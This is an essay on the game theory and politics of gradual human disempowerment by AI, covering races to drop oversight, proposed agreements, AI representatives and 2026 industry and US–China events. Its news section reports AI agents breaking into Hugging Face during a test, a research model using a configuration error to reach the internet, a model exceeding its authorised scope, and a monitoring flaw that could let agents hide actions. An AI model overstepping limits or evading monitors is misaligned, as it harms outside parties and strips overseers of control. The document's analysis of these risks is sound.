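In Andrew Critch's story of the production web, every board would like all the companies to keep checking on their AI chief executives, but each board stops checking because the others might stop. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rival companies decide every year whether to keep a slow human check on their AI systems or drop it. The table shows what each company gains that year, with the first company's gain first.

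| | Second company keeps the check | Second company drops it |
|---|---|---|
| First company keeps the check | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First company drops it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company gains more by dropping the check, whatever its rival does. It gains 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the check, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival drops it. Both therefore drop the check and gain 1 each, when they could have gained 3 each by keeping it.

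### When fear of retaliation is enough

The result can change if the companies expect to face each other every year. Suppose each keeps the check for as long as its rival does, but drops it for good if the rival ever does. Let δ be how much a company cares about a gain next year compared with the same gain now. It is below 1 if the company is impatient, or if it thinks the rivalry may end before next year. Keeping the check for ever is worth

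3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Dropping it brings 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, which is worth

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the check is at least as good as dropping it when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Two selfish companies can therefore keep a bargain without a court to enforce it, as long as next year counts at least half as much to them as this one. The table shows how this threshold changes under different versions of the game.

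| Version of the game | How much next year must count |
|---|---|
| As described above | 0.50 |
| Keeping the bargain costs each company 1 unit a year | 0.75 |
| A company can cheat for four years before its rival notices | 0.84 |
| Cheating pays 20 in the first year instead of 5 | 17/19, or 0.89 |
| The cheating company gains 5 a year for ever and its rival can't respond | No amount is enough |

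The last row is the most worrying for AI. Retaliation deters cheating only if the victim can still retaliate. If the first company to drop its checks gets so far ahead that it wins for good, cheating is worth 5/(1 − δ), which is more than the 3/(1 − δ) from keeping the agreement, however patient the company is. A more patient company is more tempted to cheat, because it puts more value on winning for ever.

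A company might still hold back if it feared its own AI. Suppose racing carries a chance *p* of losing control of the AI and getting nothing. Holding back is then better if *p* is above 40 per cent and the rival holds back too. If the rival races, a company that holds back gets nothing, so it has no selfish reason to do so. Above that threshold, each company would keep its checks if it could be sure that the other would. Good evidence of the danger and a reliable way to inspect each other could then help them more than threats would.

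Permanent retaliation is also fragile, since one misunderstanding ends cooperation for good. If the companies instead retaliate for two years and then forgive, cooperation can resume after a misunderstanding. But for the bargain to hold, they must value next year at least about 0.62 times as much as this year, compared with 0.5 under permanent retaliation.

### The price of an agreement

AI developers might be able to reach and keep such an agreement, because only a few companies and two governments lead the field, and they deal with each other all the time. If each party independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them do is 90 per cent for two parties, 74 per cent for six and 36 per cent for twenty. AI could also help people find a deal and check that everyone was keeping to it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that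 if everyone were about to lose all power, they would have an extremely strong incentive to prevent it. That incentive may not be enough, though, because both companies in the prisoner's dilemma also want the same outcome and still fail to reach it.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepted in the forum discussion that an AI system truly aligned with one person might find that person a way out of such traps. He thought the main question was how much coordination would cost. If the cost was low, things might turn out fine, but if it was high, people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". In the two-company model, a cost of 1 unit a year makes the bargain harder to keep. At 2 units, the companies do no better by keeping it than by racing.

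Duvenaud also pointed out that competition happens at many levels. Two governments might sign a treaty while the companies in each country, and the departments inside each company, kept competing. Each extra level needs its own rules and inspectors, which makes an agreement more expensive.

AI could reduce what rivals have to give up to reach an agreement. For example, an AI inspector might read every record in a rival's data centre but report only whether the rival had broken the rules, which would protect its trade secrets. But better negotiators don't always reach more deals. One of the paper's co-authors imagined several small states in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat, and thought the diplomats might compete to commit themselves first. If two states are dividing 100 units and each has programmed its diplomat to reject anything below 60, they can't agree. A state with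 a weaker diplomat might also refuse a complicated deal because it feared a hidden trap. Another participant thought people's ability to build better ways of cooperating would more likely than not outpace their ability to undermine them.

Keeping humans in control might require making some decisions permanently slower. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) expects institutions to hand decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive, until nobody is left who can do the work. He proposes deliberately slowing some decisions by requiring people to deliberate over them, and protecting the budgets of bodies that prevent disasters. In his simulation, milder safeguards move the point of no return from 15–20 years away to 25–35. He chose the equations that produce those numbers, so they are not forecasts. A state that slowed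 its own decisions would want its rivals to do the same, which is why an agreement would matter.

### If half the people ignore good advice

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that even good negotiators can't solve the problem of people who refuse to negotiate. Suppose companies are racing to remove human oversight, and half of the people in charge let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to stop. The other half think this is stupid and take no part. The race continues, and the people who tried to stop it are no safer than the rest.

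His other example was the early months of the COVID pandemic, when American rules hindered testing. If officials had had an AI to consult, half of them might have asked it how to allow the tests, while the rest asked how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassing themselves. Testing might well have stayed illegal even with the AI's help.

Byrnes was answering the argument that people who listen to good advice will keep their share of influence even if others ignore it. That can be true of investments, since a careful investor profits whatever others do, but a treaty may achieve nothing until nearly every important party has joined. He applied the same point to Paul Christiano's suggestion that AI chief executives loyal to their shareholders would see trouble coming and cooperate. For that to work, either all the shareholders would have to care enough about the long run, or all the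 AI chief executives would have to overrule the shareholders who didn't.

This is a strong objection to voluntary agreements but a weaker one to laws. If five of ten companies refuse to slow down, a voluntary agreement among the other five will probably fail. But if 51 of a legislature's 100 members take good advice, they can pass a law that covers all ten companies. The remaining difficulty is coordination between countries, because no legislature can bind both the United States and China.

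### An AI representative for everyone

In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) favors giving every person a loyal AI representative, among other remedies. Greenblatt argues that this would resolve most of the problem if people got their representatives before they lost power. The representatives would invest people's savings and warn them if they were losing control of a company or a government.

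To bring this about, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let other businesses retrain their models. Secure outside firms could hold copies and make the changes, and customers would choose between competing versions based on how well each served them. The AI companies could still make money from their models, but they would have less say over whose interests a representative served. Additional safeguards would have to stop people from using the models to make biological weapons. He called these ideas quick guesses, and he was mainly thinking about how to protect ordinary people.

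*Gradual Disempowerment* also recommends AI delegates, but in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit (2025) argues that they aren't enough, because companies and states will have them too and can pay for better ones. A person who sues a large company today may face a better legal team, but its lawyers are still human, and the person can sometimes outwit them. With AI on both sides, the person might have a cheap model and the company the most powerful one available.

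Kulveit also expects a company's AI systems to work together more easily than people's representatives would, because the company's systems can share information and pursue one goal, while the representatives have clients who want different things. He concludes that people would also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. One reader answered that personal representatives could cooperate much better than human negotiators do, so companies would not be alone in having this advantage. There is little evidence either way. Kulveit's research group tried to study how AI systems of unequal ability bargain with one another, but the group lacked funding and had to cut the work to almost nothing.

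Another critic argued that AI advisers may become good enough too late to help workers. While the advisers are fairly weak, people with money, skill and free time get the most out of them, and a corporate legal department has more of all three than a tired worker does. By the time the advisers are good enough that these advantages no longer matter, AI may already have taken the worker's job. The critic also asked what a representative could do for someone with no savings and nothing to sell. One possible answer is that rival parties and companies want different laws, so some of them would look for allies among ordinary people, who could bargain with their votes for as long as votes counted.

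The state might also interfere. If it paid for everyone's representative, it could require each one to put the law above the wishes of the person it represents, and the state could then change the law. The representatives were supposed to protect people from an untrustworthy state, but people would need a trustworthy state to get them.

Most of these objections explain how companies or rulers could gain power over everyone else. A reader of Kulveit's post asked why companies would act in ways that were catastrophic for their own shareholders, and unequal representatives don't explain that. The co-author who imagined the AI diplomats compared people to monkeys with loyal human advocates. Other humans, who don't care about monkeys, grow richer and bid up the price of the forest until the monkeys have to sell. The monkeys lose because those other humans already own property and have their own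 aims. For the analogy to apply to people, AI systems or institutions outside human control would first have to own property and have their own aims too.

### Companies acting alone in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this decision for a company that can't count on its rivals to stop as well.

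OpenAI has paused training twice. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

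OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

These decisions support Greenblatt's view that people in charge will act to keep control of their own systems. OpenAI needed no agreement with its rivals, because it had its own reasons not to train or sell agents that broke into other companies. The pauses were also short. An 11-day stop leaves a company about 2 per cent behind if its rivals double their resources every year, and about 22 per cent behind if they double them every month. OpenAI's choice to pause when it would fall only slightly behind is weak evidence of what it or anyone else would do when a pause would set them back that far.

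Outsiders also had trouble checking the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified this. A rival relying on OpenAI to keep an agreement would want to know whether the weaknesses had been fixed.

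### Promises between rivals

A company's unilateral restraint lasts only as long as the company wants it to. In a joint promise, each party at least knows what the others have said they will do, and a party that breaks the promise loses some of the others' trust. A binding agreement also gives somebody the power to punish a breach.

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, but it couldn't bind their employers. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It calls for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on how fast it moves, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do alone. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario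 Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

This was a small success for cooperation, since one company moved first and its rival followed. Evaluators inside both companies could also make a later agreement easier to check. But neither company had promised to slow down. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry had no need to slow down, though he noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Byrnes's objection applies because one leading company remains unconvinced.

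On 29 September six companies, including Meta, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House to police their own AI development. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The audits could still help, because companies that trust each other's audits have less reason to fear that a rival is secretly cutting corners. The accord would do more to prevent a race if it also limited what the companies could build and penalized any that exceeded the limits.

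Companies can't settle the rivalry between countries by making promises to one another. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on what Trump calls super intelligence, his term for AI in general. The talks were to begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The deal also includes a direct line for warnings about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

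By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that this work had begun. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The warning line is clearly useful in a repeated game. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese company, a quick and believable explanation could stop China from treating the break-in as an attack and retaliating.

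Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

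This is the closest the two governments came to agreeing on this issue in 2026, but neither put it in writing after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is also unclear what counts as being involved. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target is involved in the decision, even if he always approves what the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments spelled out which decisions humans must make. He said that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents, so each side has a reason to give officers less time to decide.

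A binding treaty would need much more than this. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. In an essay on 22 November, however, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

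### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that most accounts of a gradual loss of control leave out political pressure of this kind. They assume, he says, that AI will keep advancing and spreading without society intervening. One model he criticises, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, explicitly assumes that nothing except limited resources disrupts progress. Kulveit and colleagues don't state this assumption, but he thinks they describe only the feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence and leave out the feedback that would slow it.

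Jedlička can point to many historical examples of such resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI, and protesters have held hunger strikes and tried to corrupt companies' training data. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the textile workers did. He imagines society dividing into a bloc whose income depends on AI and another that has lost work or freedom because of it.

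He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to change how it develops. This could happen before the technology arrives. A forecast that AI will take control might then prove false because enough people believed it and acted on it.

Public anger changes the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose voters punish any government that drops its checks on AI, which lowers that government's payoff by 3 units. Dropping the checks now yields 2 units instead of 5 if the other country keeps its checks, and −2 instead of 1 if it doesn't. Keeping the checks is then the better choice in both cases, even without a treaty or threat of retaliation.

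But this works for both countries only if both governments fear their people. If one of them can ignore or suppress public anger, it still gains 5 by racing while its rival holds back and gets nothing. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in different political systems, and mentions the Chinese Communist Party's strong grip on society and public debate. Protest in one country could therefore restrain that country alone, unless its government used the pressure at home as a reason to negotiate with the other.

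Resistance can also fail. Jedlička accepts that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived, and that a crushed revolt may strengthen the authorities for decades. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before any unrest broke out. Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility of revolt but expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt that the transition would be smooth, but it is weaker evidence about the outcome. The outcome depends partly on whether people resist while governments still need their work, taxes and willingness to serve as soldiers.
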